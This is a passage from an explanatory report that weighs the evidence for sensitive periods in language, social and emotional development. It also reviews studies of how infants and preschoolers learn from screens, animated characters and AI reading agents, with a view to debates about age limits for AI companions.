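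In the real data, the best-fitting model had the learning rate start to fall at 17.4 years. That model accounted for 89% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to, compared with 66% for a model in which the rate never changed and 70% for one in which it dropped once and then stayed level. The estimated age was similar for grammar that native speakers master by 7 or 8 (17.3) and grammar they master later (18.2).

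In the same dataset, immersion learners who started by age 10 to 12 ended up at about the level of people who were bilingual from birth. Those who started later ended up lower, by roughly 0.07 standard deviations for each year of delay. This cutoff is much earlier than 17.4 because grammar takes so long to perfect. Native speakers improved until about 30, although most of the gain came in the first 10 to 20 years, and a person who starts at 14 has only about three years of learning at the full rate. Anyone who cites this research in support of an age limit therefore has to choose between 10 to 12, the latest age to start without a lasting disadvantage, and 17.4, the age at which the ability itself declines.

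Newport objected to the 30-year learning time, on which the estimate of 17.4 depends. As Bruce Bower reported in *Science News*, she pointed to hundreds of studies in which children had largely learned their native language by age 7, and in which second-language learners did best if they started at around 5. Hartshorne and colleagues do not dispute that young children know most of their grammar. Their youngest native speakers, at about 7, already scored very well. They wanted to explain why adult learners so rarely match adult natives. Most people who spoke only English missed fewer than three of the 95 questions, so both that gap and the estimate rest on small differences near the top of the scale.

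### A sharp edge or a slope

The original paper gave no margin of error for 17.4, and its model favoured sharp drops. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, addressed both problems. They added more than 460,000 test-takers, weighted the questions by difficulty, and fitted a curve that could bend gently or sharply. Their estimates of the age at which the learning rate had fallen by 5% were all close to 18, and the widest 95% confidence interval ran from 17.0 to 19.3.

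This makes it unlikely that sampling noise or one choice of curve produced the result. The new analysis was not an independent replication, though, because about three-fifths of its participants were the original test-takers and everyone took the same quiz.

van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalysed the original data and reached a different conclusion. They fitted the model to each type of learner separately instead of assuming one turning point for everybody. For three of the groups, a curve with no break fitted better.

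| Data and method | Age at which the learning rate turns down |
|---|---|
| Original data, one turning point for everyone | 17.4 |
| Enlarged data, original curve | about 18.3 |
| Enlarged data, more flexible curve | about 17.9 |
| Original data, people who grew up with English only | no break |
| Original data, bilinguals from birth | no break |
| Original data, early immersion learners | no break |
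| Original data, later immersion learners | 19.0 |
| Original data, non-immersion learners | 18.6 |

The missing breaks are weaker evidence against a drop than they look. People who have heard English since birth have been learning it for as long as they have been alive, so the effects of age and practice are as hard to separate in those groups as they were for children who entered an orphanage at birth. By 17 they also score close to the ceiling, where a fall in learning rate would barely change their scores. Pooling the groups solves this problem because late starters have had fewer years of practice at the same age, but it works only if r(age) is the same for everyone. Van der Slik and colleagues reject that assumption.

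Researchers who accept the 2018 estimate also disagree about what happens after the drop. *A theoretically driven and empirically grounded calculation for language dominance* (2026), which builds a measure of how bilingual a person is, uses the 2018 model's results but caps the potential of anyone who starts after 18 at about 80% of the maximum. Hartshorne and colleagues found that the decline continues with no floor.

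### Why might learning slow at 18?

Van der Slik and colleagues attribute the breaks at ages 18.6 and 19.0 to schooling. In their view, language learning changes along with personal and social circumstances at that age, without any developmental shift in the brain's capacity to learn.

The quiz data cannot easily settle this because the formula uses only the product of input and learning rate. In the invented example, the person who started at 18 scored 0.39 because the learning rate had halved. The score would have been the same if the rate had stayed constant and the person had received half as much English each year after leaving school. The model allows the amount of input to differ between groups of learners, but not to change when a person turns 18. Such a change is quite likely for non-immersion learners because they often depend on lessons.

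Hartshorne and colleagues list the move to work or professional education as a possible cause of the decline, along with late changes in the brain and interference from the first language. They consider puberty an unlikely explanation because the decline comes too late and girls do not show it earlier than boys. They suggest comparing cultures, or people on different educational tracks within one culture. If the decline moved with the school-leaving age, that would be strong evidence that leaving school causes it.

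The linguist James Flege goes further in *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning* (2018), attributing most of the difference between early and late learners to the amount and quality of the language they hear. Chen and Hartshorne reply that the share of people who call English one of their main languages falls smoothly with starting age, with no abrupt change in late adolescence. But the drop in their model depends on a learner's current age, so a smooth curve by starting age does not rule out a loss of input at 18.

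Experiments with artificial neural networks can help test whether a first language gets in the way of a second. A network does not mature, so any handicap from starting the second language late would have to come from what it has already learned. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found no such handicap in language models. This is evidence against the idea that experience alone produces the human pattern, but only weak evidence, because these models learn very differently from people. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) follows up with speech models. It starts from the same position as research on people, which is that an age effect is broadly accepted but its exact timing and the shape of the decline are still debated.

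### Deaf children who miss a first language

Second-language learners have all had a language since infancy, but some deaf children have not. More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*), and many get neither full access to speech nor any exposure to a sign language in their early years. A first language is an expected experience in the strict sense, and these children can miss it while living in ordinary families. Their deprivation is therefore narrower than that of the Romanian orphans, who lacked almost everything.

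Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002), in *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, compared deaf and hearing adults who had learned a new language later in life. Those who had learned a language in infancy did about equally well in the new one, whether they were deaf or hearing. Deaf adults with little early language did poorly. This pattern held whether the early and later languages were signed or spoken. Early experience of any language seems to prepare a person to learn others.

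The deficits can last for decades. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 deaf adults aged 35 to 70 who had all used American Sign Language daily for at least 30 years. Those who first encountered it after age 12 left out required parts of signs and used them inconsistently. Even those who started at 4 to 6 scored lower on this kind of grammar than people who had signed from birth. All of them understood basic word order nearly perfectly, but *Argument ordering in simple sentences* (2024) found that signers who acquire their first language late can have trouble with word order too.

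For comparison, immersion learners who started English in their late twenties eventually outscored native speakers aged about 7 on the English quiz. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but missing a first language clearly does more damage than starting a second one late. The deaf adults' results still don't show whether the damage came from starting late or from the years without language, because a child who first meets a language at 12 has also gone without one for 12 years.

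Age estimates for first-language learning are much lower than 17.4, and they vary. Friedmann (2015) reviewed children who had missed early language through isolation or hearing impairment, or whose brains had developed abnormally because of a vitamin deficiency, and put the end of the critical period for first-language grammar in the first year of life. A vitamin deficiency can damage the brain directly, so those cases do not isolate the effect of missing language. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, found that deaf people's accuracy in judging British Sign Language grammar fell with starting age only up to about 8. Cormier and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a difference between learners, not to a window closing at 8. The later starters seemed to have English as a first language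 and may have used it to learn to sign.

To reconcile the early and late ages, Hartshorne and colleagues suggest that exposure to a spoken or signed language in infancy may itself preserve the ability to learn grammar into the late teens. This would be the opposite of what happens in kittens, whose sensitive period lasts longer when they are reared in darkness. Studies of language can't establish whether social development works the same way, but if it does, a teenager who had grown up among people would resemble a second-language learner much more than a child without any language.

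### Accent, grammar and vocabulary

The quiz tested written grammar, and its results do not apply to other parts of language. The window for learning speech sounds seems to close earlier, since infants already lose some sensitivity to foreign sounds in their first year. Flege, Yeni-Komshian and Liu (1999) studied 240 Koreans who had moved to the United States between the ages of 1 and 23 and had lived there for 15 years on average. The later they had arrived, the stronger their accents and the lower their grammar scores. By contrast, the ability to learn new words appears to stay constant in adulthood, according to Scientific American's *At What Age Does Our Ability to Learn a New Language*.

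Even within signing, some skills depend more than others on the age of learning. Nielson and Mayberry found that the age at which people learned American Sign Language affected how they produced real signs but not invented ones. So even for language, the best-measured case, there is no single age at which the sensitive period ends.

A lower learning rate also does not mean that adults have stopped learning. According to Chen and Hartshorne, the rate in the 2018 model fell by about half at age 17.4, so a great deal of learning can still happen after that. Adults who begin a language late can become fluent, and many go on improving for decades. An 18-year-old is past the estimated age of decline and so less responsive to experience, but still learns from it.

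## Is adolescence a sensitive period for social experience?

Social and emotional development is harder to study than language because it has no agreed input and nothing like a grammar test. In *Is there evidence for sensitive periods in emotional development?*, Woodard and Pollak (2020) describe why the concept of a sensitive period is difficult to apply here. They argue that emotional development relies on several complex processes, such as recognising faces, responding to rewards and learning what to fear, which probably have different, overlapping sensitive periods. But it is still an open question whether reading emotion in faces has a sensitive period, according to the systematic review *Effects of Early Neglect Experience on Recognition and Processing of Facial Expressions*.

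Woodard and Pollak also warn that the literature often confuses a sensitive period with an effect of early experience. Suppose a girl whose classmates bully her at 12 still distrusts people at 25. The bullying has had a lasting effect, but she may have learned from it just as she would have at any other age. A 30-year-old whose colleagues bullied him for as long might be just as distrustful 13 years later. Woodard and Pollak want models that predict children's behaviour from their earlier experience, and such models could help distinguish the two explanations. If a model in which people learn at the same rate at every age predicts behaviour as well as one in which the rate peaks in adolescence, there is no need to assume a sensitive period.

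Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin agree that the human evidence is thin, but they think better methods could improve it. One is substitution, which changes the character of an input instead of removing it. For example, researchers found a sensitive period for processing faces by training infants of different ages with picture books of human and monkey faces. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin also propose studying input that arrives on time but is sparse or poor, which is much more common than complete deprivation. They also suggest testing whether enrichment programmes work better at some ages than others.

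Researchers could run a substitution experiment with AI by varying how readily a chatbot agrees with its users, giving every age group the same number of hours with it, and later testing how participants deal with people. Research on rodents gives some reason to expect that social learning differs with age. The drug MDMA can reopen a sensitive period in which rodents learn to find social contact rewarding, which implies that this period normally closes.

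### From a changing brain to a sensitive period

The neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore has done much to develop the idea that adolescence is a sensitive period for social life. In *The Developing Social Brain*, Blakemore (2010) described adolescence as a time when the brain systems people use to understand one another are reorganised. In 2014, she and Kathryn Mills asked in the title of a review whether adolescence is a sensitive period for sociocultural processing, roughly how people take in and adapt to the society around them. In *The developing adolescent brain*, Blakemore (2026) concluded that research had redefined adolescence as a sensitive period of adaptation. Some other researchers also treat the matter as settled. *Investigative Approaches to Resilient Emotion Regulation Neurodevelopment*, for instance, calls adolescence an established biological sensitive period for the brain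 systems that handle emotion.

The argument starts from brain scans, which show that grey matter volume in the cortex peaks in late childhood and then declines until the mid- to late twenties. This seems to be partly because the brain removes connections between neurons, a process called synaptic pruning. Peter Huttenlocher discovered this by counting connections in brains from people who had died at different ages. In parts of the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, the density of connections rose until late childhood and fell throughout adolescence. Only one of the brains he studied came from someone between 15 and 32, but other researchers later found the same pattern in 32 brains from people aged one week to 91 years.

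Pruning also depends on activity, with frequently used connections more likely to survive than idle ones. Blakemore infers that an adolescent's surroundings help determine which circuits remain, which would make these years a time of both opportunity and vulnerability.

This evidence shows that the brain is still changing in adolescence, and it suggests a way for experience to affect those changes. It doesn't show that a given amount of social experience has a larger or more lasting effect at 15 than at 30. It also doesn't show which kinds of experience matter, since schoolwork and music practice activate connections too. And if a changing brain were enough to establish a sensitive period, the period would run well into the twenties. Blakemore writes that there is no single age at which a brain becomes adult, that individuals vary widely, and that neuroscience alone isn't enough to set legal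 ages.

### Stronger reactions to peers

Experiments on how people respond to their peers are more direct. In one common design, a participant plays an online game in which the other players appear to start leaving them out. Blakemore cites studies in which being left out lowered adolescents' mood more than adults', and produced a stronger response in brain regions associated with distress.

Adolescents also pay more attention to one another's opinions. When researchers told people how risky others thought a situation was, most age groups gave more weight to adults' opinions than to teenagers'. Those aged 12 to 14 gave more weight to teenagers' opinions, and those aged 15 to 18 were influenced equally by both. In a driving simulator, adolescents took no more risks than adults when alone, but having friends present made adolescents take more risks and had no effect on adults. Peer influence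 can also be good. The example of generous peers affected young adolescents' charitable donations more than adults'.

These experiments meet two of the requirements for showing a sensitive period unusually well. They compare adolescents with adults, and they give everyone the same treatment, such as being left out of the same game for the same number of minutes. But they don't follow participants afterward, so we can't tell whether a teenager's stronger reaction to exclusion lasts more than an hour.

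Differences in circumstances could also explain the reaction. Blakemore points out that many children move in early adolescence from a small primary school to a large secondary school with an unstable social hierarchy. A 13-year-old who has to face the same classmates every day has more reason to fear exclusion than an adult who can change jobs or see other friends, and adults might be just as sensitive in the same position. Blakemore therefore regards much conformity among teenagers as socially rational.

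Brain imaging has not settled whether adolescence is a sensitive period for social experience. According to the review *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers*, the theories behind much of the imaging research are too general to test rigorously, and the results have been inconsistent.

Research on maltreatment comes closer to measuring lasting effects. *Childhood Maltreatment, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation* asked people what maltreatment they had experienced at each age of childhood, then used machine learning to find which types and ages best predicted depression. The most important predictor was emotional abuse by peers at 14 for females and non-verbal emotional abuse by parents at 14 for males. Emotional neglect at 12 was typically the second most important for both.

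Such precise ages should be treated with caution. People who are depressed may remember their childhood differently from others. Children bullied at 14 have often been bullied at 13 too, so very small differences may determine which age an algorithm selects. The analysis also covers only childhood, so it can't show whether bullying at 14 does more lasting harm than bullying at 34.

### Isolation in rodents and teenagers

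If AI companions cause harm by displacing social contact, the most relevant experiments are those that take it away. Researchers can isolate rodents at any age. Rodent adolescence lasts from about 21 to 60 days after birth, and the animals spend much of it seeking playmates. Blakemore reports that even 24 hours of isolation in this period can make them more anxious and more responsive to social rewards and alcohol. Isolation for a week or longer has more severe and lasting effects, including aggression and overreaction to stress.

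Isolation affects the brain's dopamine system, which is involved in reward and motivation, more in adolescence than before weaning or in adulthood. Adolescent isolation increases dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, and reduces dopamine activity in the prefrontal cortex. This is the clearest evidence in any mammal for an adolescent sensitive period for social contact, because researchers imposed the isolation and compared different ages. The pattern does not hold for every outcome, since isolation makes it harder for adult rodents as well as adolescent ones to unlearn a fear.

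The isolation is also far more extreme than what most teenagers experience. A week is about a sixth of a rodent's adolescence. By Blakemore's definition, human adolescence lasts from about age 10 to 24, so a sixth of it would be more than two years. A teenager who spends an extra hour a day with a chatbot still sees people at home and at school.

Experiments on humans have used much shorter periods of isolation. In one study, 40 teenagers aged 16 to 19 each spent three and a half to four hours alone in a room on two separate days. On one day they had puzzles, books and homework but no contact with anyone. On the other they could use their phones and laptops freely, and on average they spent 47% of the time in touch with people, mostly friends and mostly by text message. Two papers report on these teenagers, *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* (Towner, Thomas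 and colleagues, 2024) and *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025).

After three hours without contact, participants' loneliness had risen by 1.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 when they had phones and could message friends. Positive mood fell by 0.74 in both conditions, so messaging friends relieved some of the loneliness but had no detectable effect on positive mood.

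The teenagers then did several computer tasks. After total isolation they decided faster whether to work for a reward than after isolation with phones, especially when the reward was large and came with pictures of people socialising. In a gambling game they adapted better the first time the winning option changed, although their overall accuracy was no higher. In another task they learned that a coloured shape sometimes came just before an unpleasant metallic screech. After isolation they found the shape more unpleasant and anxiety-provoking than in an ordinary session, and access to a phone made no significant difference.

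The finding about threat is weaker than the finding about rewards because it depends on a comparison with the ordinary session, which always came first. Practice or familiarity could have affected that comparison, although the researchers checked for order effects and found none. They varied the order of the two isolation days, so comparisons between those days do not have this problem.

Neither paper shows whether teenagers are more sensitive than adults. Tomova and colleagues state that their experiment allows no inference about age. They chose their sample size using pilot data from 19 people aged 18 to 24, whose loneliness rose by 0.47 standard deviations after four hours. That figure can't be reliably compared with the 1.04 in the younger group, because the pilot was small and came from a different experiment, and most of its age range still counts as adolescence on Blakemore's definition.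 The researchers gave the tasks immediately after isolation, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted until the next day. Because the teenagers were messaging real people, the benefit of having a phone does not show how an AI companion would affect them.

### Stress hormones at puberty

The best human evidence that a sensitive period reopens in adolescence concerns the stress response. Levels of the hormone cortisol normally rise when a person faces a threat, but they tend to rise less in children who left institutions after about age two than in other children.

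*The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* (Filetti, Kane-Grade and Gunnar, 2023) describes research that followed children adopted from institutions into families. Their stress response stayed blunted until puberty, then became less blunted over several years as the same individuals moved through the stages of puberty. Megan Gunnar and others call this recalibration. They think the stress system adjusts to its surroundings once around birth and infancy, and again around puberty.

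The timing makes this persuasive. If living in a good home were enough to restore the response at any age, recovery should have begun soon after adoption. Following the same children also rules out the possibility that the more mature ones had healthier responses all along.

But puberty might increase the cortisol response regardless of a child's surroundings. Children who were still living in harsh conditions when they reached puberty would be a useful comparison. If puberty makes the stress system responsive to its surroundings, their response should stay blunted, but if hormones alone are responsible for the increase, it should recover too. Filetti and colleagues acknowledge that the clearest evidence for a second calibration period comes from rodents.

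The finding also has limited relevance to the worry about AI companions. The experience that seems to matter is the safety of a child's home, and the outcome is a hormone response, not the ability to make friends. If anything, the finding supports Colich and colleagues' suggestion that adolescence can be a second chance for children who were deprived early. It would take much more evidence to conclude that ordinary teenagers are vulnerable to small changes in their social lives.

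### Social media and life satisfaction at each age

The closest test involving a digital technology is *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022), which used a British household survey of 72,287 people aged 10 to 80, who each took part up to seven times between 2011 and 2018. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. They also reported how long they spent chatting or interacting with friends on social media on a normal school day or weekday, choosing from five categories that ranged from none to seven hours or more.

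In a simple comparison between people, heavy social media use was most strongly linked to low satisfaction in early adolescence. Between ages 12 and 15, the link also differed by sex, with especially low satisfaction among girls who were very heavy users. At 16 to 21, both the lightest and the heaviest users were less satisfied than those in between. These comparisons don't show whether social media lowers satisfaction or unhappy people use it more.

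Orben and colleagues therefore followed 17,409 participants aged 10 to 21 from year to year. Their model estimates each person's usual levels of social media use and satisfaction, and then examines departures from those levels. In simplified form:

next year's departure in satisfaction = a × this year's departure in satisfaction + b(age, sex) × this year's departure in social media use

The coefficient b has much the same role as w(age) in the formula for sensitive periods. For girls aged 12, b was −0.14. If a girl of that age moved up one category from her usual level, say from 1–3 hours a day to 4–6, the model predicts that her satisfaction a year later will be 0.14 points lower than expected on the seven-point scale.

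| Age when researchers measured use | b for girls | b for boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 11 | −0.11† | −0.05 |
| 12 | −0.14† | 0.02 |
| 13 | −0.08† | −0.05 |
| 14 | −0.04 | −0.10† |
| 15 | 0.01 | −0.18† |
| 16 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 19 | −0.16† | −0.16† |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Orben and colleagues identified windows of sensitivity at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both. They suggested that puberty might explain the earlier windows, since girls reach it sooner, and that leaving home might explain the one at 19. They called both explanations speculative because the survey had no data on puberty or the relevant social changes.

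Because the model compares people with themselves, stable differences such as personality or a difficult family background are much less likely to explain the results. It also adjusts for the possibility that older teenagers may spend more time online, because it estimates the effect of a given increase in use. Besides testing each age separately, the researchers compared several versions of the model, and the one in which b could vary with age and sex was by far the most likely to be the best (a weight of 99.2%).

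However, that comparison supports some variation by age and sex, not the particular windows. The estimate for girls was −0.08 at 13, which counts as inside a window, and −0.07 at 16, which does not. Researchers would need much more data to tell those two numbers apart. The table also has 22 estimates, so about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if social media had no effect at any age. A strict correction for the number of tests would leave four of the seven significant results: girls at 12, boys at 15, and both sexes at 19. There is therefore fairly good evidence that sensitivity is elevated at some ages, but poor evidence for where the windows begin and end.

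The result at 19 makes it harder to use this study to justify an age limit of 18. For boys, the estimates at 15 and 19 are almost the same. For girls, the estimate is practically zero at 15 and largest at 19. The researchers could not extend this analysis to older adults because the survey asked older adults about social media only every third wave, so it is unclear whether 19 is the end of adolescent sensitivity or whether similar peaks occur at 25 or 40.

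All the effects are small. The largest, for boys at 15, is less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale for one extra category of use. Small effects can add up if they recur over many years, as Orben and colleagues point out, but most of the yearly estimates are close to zero.

The effects may also not be causal, because the model cannot rule out something that changes during a particular year and affects both use and satisfaction. A girl who falls out with her friends at 12 might spend more time online that year and still be unhappy the next, even if social media did her no harm. If such events are more common or more painful at certain ages, they could by themselves make those ages look like a sensitive period. Satisfaction also seems to affect use. People whose satisfaction fell below their usual level tended to use slightly more social media a year later, and this link did not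 vary detectably with age or sex. The data on use are people's own rough estimates, which adds error.

*Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, gives further reason for caution. It found that the effects of social media were small at best, ran in both directions between use and life satisfaction, differed by gender, and depended on the method of analysis. A replication would be most convincing if researchers specified the ages in advance and tested them in another group of young people, using records of actual use and a measure of puberty.

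It would still be a study of social media. Survey respondents reported how much time they spent interacting with friends, whereas an AI companion takes the place of the friend. Social media also exposes teenagers to comparison with their peers and to public judgement, and private conversations with a machine may involve neither.

### How much of the requirement the human evidence meets

Different studies of people meet different parts of the three-part standard for a sensitive period.

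| Evidence | Does the effect differ by age? | Equal dose? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion games | Yes, stronger in adolescents than adults | Yes | Unknown |
| Peer maltreatment and depression | Some ages in childhood stand out; no adult exposure | Uncertain, from memory | Yes, if memories are accurate |
| Four hours of isolation | Unknown, teenagers only | Yes | Unknown |
| Cortisol recovery after adoption | Changes with puberty; nobody adopted as an adult | No | Continues over several years |
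| Social media and satisfaction | Yes, between 10 and 20; no older adults | By statistical adjustment | One year at most ages tested is undetectable; small effects at a few |

No line of human evidence meets all three requirements, and combining the lines doesn't meet them either, because they concern different experiences and outcomes. For example, adolescents feel worse than adults after a game, and bullied teenagers are more often depressed later, but these findings together do not show that bullying causes more lasting depression in teenagers than in adults.

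Researchers can't ethically isolate teenagers for months, so the missing evidence doesn't show that adolescents are no different from adults. Rodent experiments can test the idea of a sensitive period properly, and they tend to support it. Together with adolescents' stronger reactions to peers, these experiments make it plausible that some kinds of social experience have a larger lasting effect in human adolescence than in adulthood. But researchers have not yet identified which experiences would have this effect, or at what ages it would begin and end.

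The pandemic may offer a better test than any experiment. Lockdowns cut people of all ages off from their friends during the same months, so researchers can compare those who were 14 at the time with those who were 24 or 34 and see whether any differences persist. They would have to account for somewhat different levels of isolation, because a teenager whose school closed may have lost more daily company than an adult who lived with a partner.

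## How do young children respond to machines that talk to them?

The human evidence for sensitive periods is strongest for the first few years of life, so a lasting effect of socially interactive AI would be least surprising at those ages. Experiments with talking machines are also easier to run than experiments on isolation, because a researcher can replace a person with a machine for half an hour without hurting anyone. But most of these experiments measure whether a child learns a word or follows a story, rather than how the child gets on with other people.

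### Why infants learn from a partner who answers

Psychologists call a partner contingent when the partner's actions come soon after the child's and are related to them, a definition used in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*. A father who says "ball" just after his baby babbles at a ball is contingent, while a radio is not because it plays the same thing whatever the child does.

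*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment that isolated the effect of timing on nine-month-olds' babbling. Some mothers answered their babies' babbling with vowels, and others answered with words that alternated consonants and vowels. The babies shifted their babbling toward whichever kind of sound they heard. Babies did not make this shift when they heard recordings of their mothers' responses that were out of step with their own babbling.

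A prompt reply encourages a baby to babble again, and a reply about whatever the baby is looking at makes a word's meaning easier to guess. If the reply is unrelated to the baby's interest, the baby may give up on the exchange, according to the review *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*. The review also describes a programme that trained parents of 12-month-olds to notice what interested their child and talk about it. In poorer families, the children of trained parents then learned words faster. Another programme, which coached parents from the time their babies were six months old, produced more back-and-forth conversation and larger vocabularies at 18 months. So contingent replies from parents seem to cause some of the learning associated with them.

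Infants can also detect contingency when no person is involved. In *Did I just do that?*, six-month-olds learned within five minutes that their voices controlled coloured shapes on a tablet. A machine can therefore meet the timing requirement, but that doesn't mean infants learn from it as they would from a person.

### Mandarin from a person and from a recording

Infants' sensitivity to foreign speech sounds falls sharply between 6 and 12 months. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds. They randomly assigned 32 infants to hear Mandarin or English in twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. A native speaker sat about three feet away, read children's books and played with toys, making frequent eye contact and using the infants' names.

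The infants then heard a repeated Mandarin syllable and had to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one that English speakers find hard to distinguish from it. Guessing would give 50%. The ten infants who completed the Mandarin sessions averaged 65.7%, and the eleven who completed the English sessions averaged 56.7%. Five hours of Mandarin had brought the Mandarin group to about the level of infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

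Kuhl and colleagues then played another 32 infants DVD recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys, either with video or as sound alone. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard only English, even though the recordings contained about 50% more Mandarin syllables than the live sessions.

The infants' failure to learn from the DVD could be due to the lack of a physically present person or the lack of replies, so the experiment doesn't show that babies cannot learn from machines. The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at about 3.5 in the live sessions, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. The video group learned no more than the sound-only group despite paying more attention, which suggests that attention is not the whole explanation, but they still paid much less attention than the infants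 in the live sessions.

The experiment also does not establish a timing effect, since all the infants were the same age. Kuhl and colleagues did suggest that language in a social setting is an expected experience for infants of this age. If so, a machine would have to supply more than the sounds of speech to replace that experience.

### Replies without a person in the room

On a video call, a person can respond to a child without being physically present. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment in which children aged 24 to 30 months heard invented verbs, such as "meeping" for turning a toy in a particular way. An experimenter taught the verbs in person or by video chat, while a third group watched a recording of her chatting with another child. *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task*, by Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley, summarizes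 this research and reports that the toddlers learned equally well in person and by video chat. Those who watched the recording showed no sign of learning the verbs.

*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) cast doubt on the idea that contingency, or responding to the child, was what screens lacked. It tested contingency separately from physical presence, with a larger sample of 176 toddlers. A woman, either in the room or on a screen, put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, then looked into one of them and said "I see a modi!" In the responsive versions, she used the child's name and paused if the child became distracted. In the others, she kept to a script. The toddlers then had four chances to pick out the modi, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

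| Speaker | Average score at 24 months | Average score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64† | 3.09† |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95† |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

† Reliably better than guessing.

Neither age group reliably learned the word from the screen, even when the woman on it responded to them. But the differences between the four versions were not statistically significant among the 24-month-olds, so the data do not establish that they learned more from the responsive speaker in person than on screen. The 30-month-olds learned more in person overall, and their score of 2.55 with the responsive speaker on screen may reflect a little learning that the study was too small to confirm.

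Troseth and colleagues think toddlers need help to understand that a person on a screen is talking to them. In an earlier study, 24-month-olds followed spoken directions about three times as often from someone in the room as from someone on television. The gap closed when the person on screen first spent five minutes playing Simon Says, chatting with the parent and pointing out a sticker under the child's chair. The toddlers in the later study had no such introduction and had never used video chat, because the researchers collected the data before it was common. Children who now video chat with their grandparents every week might do better, although studies so far have not found that prior video chat improves learning.

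The difficulty also seems to fade with age. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports equal benefits from all three formats. "Pseudo-contingent" video only imitates a conversation, as when a television character asks a question and pauses for the answer. If preschoolers can learn a story's contents from such a video, they don't need real responsiveness for this kind of learning.

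### A program in place of the person

*Toddler word learning from contingent screens with and without human presence* (Tsuji, Fievet and Cristia, 2020) provides the most direct comparison of human and animated teachers for infants. An experimenter in the room, the same experimenter on a video call, or an animated character taught each 16-month-old two new words. The character was programmed to follow the child's gaze, smile and name the object on the same schedule as the experimenter. To keep the conditions alike, the experimenter on the call could see only where the child was looking. Only the toddlers taught in person scored above chance. Those taught by the animated character did significantly worse than the in-person group, and the video call group's scores overlapped with both.

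Infants may still learn something from an artificial teacher. In *Communicative cues in the absence of a human interaction partner*, Tsuji, Jincho and colleagues (2020) showed 36 Japanese 12-month-olds an animated character that named objects. The infants later looked more at the correct object when the character had reacted to their gaze and indicated the object it was naming than when it had done neither. The study compared two versions of the character and included no human teacher, so its result is compatible with the one for 16-month-olds.

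Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley used a faceless shape that jumped and beeped to teach words to toddlers aged 14 to 17 months. The toddlers followed the direction in which the shape turned whether or not it had responded to them, but they did not learn the words. After a responsive shape had named an object, they looked more at that object even when they heard a different word, so the shape's responsiveness drew their attention to the object without teaching them its name. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants* reports that even a humanoid robot's gaze guided infants' attention to an object less than a person's did.

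The machines in these experiments were crude by current standards. A toy that runs on a large language model can ask a three-year-old a question about what the child just said, so these experiments may underestimate what children learn from current machines.

These findings also complicate warnings about AI and babies. If a one-year-old learns little from a machine, time with it instead of a parent is a real loss, but the machine may not do much to teach the child bad social habits. Displacement is therefore the more plausible danger in infancy, and altered input becomes more plausible as children get better at learning from machines.

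This inference assumes that word learning is a fair guide to other kinds of learning, which it may not be. Troseth and colleagues cite experiments in which infants who had watched an unresponsive person on video later reacted less to someone trying to engage them over a live link. These infants apparently learned what to expect from people on screens. The experiments don't answer the more important question of whether the way a machine responds could also change what infants expect from people in the room.

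### Reading stories with a machine

The best evidence on preschoolers comes from Ying Xu and others, who have tested machines that carry out dialogic reading, in which the reader stops to ask questions and responds to the child's answers. *Same benefits, different communication patterns* describes a randomised experiment with 90 children aged three to six. Either a smart speaker or an adult told them a story, asked questions and gave feedback. The smart speaker's questions improved the children's understanding of the story as much as the adult's did, but the children talked to it differently.

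In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children of the same ages to hear a story from a machine or an adult, with the reader either asking questions or only narrating. With both kinds of reader, children who were asked questions understood the story better, and said more that was relevant to it and less that was not. But with about 29 children in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the adult.

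Two other trials extended the research to different children:

- In *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading*, 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language read an e-book with either an agent based on a large language model or a parent. Those who read with the agent understood the story better, and they did about as well in vocabulary and retelling, both immediately and on delayed tests.
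- Cheng, Yin and colleagues, in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, tested 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, whose average age was nearly six. As the title indicates, the benefit was for those whose language was already good.

The designers built the agent to ask teaching questions, while the parents it outperformed read in the traditional way. An adult trained to ask the same questions might have done as well or better. The Beijing result matters because people often propose such machines for children who get little conversation at home, and some of those children may be the least able to benefit.

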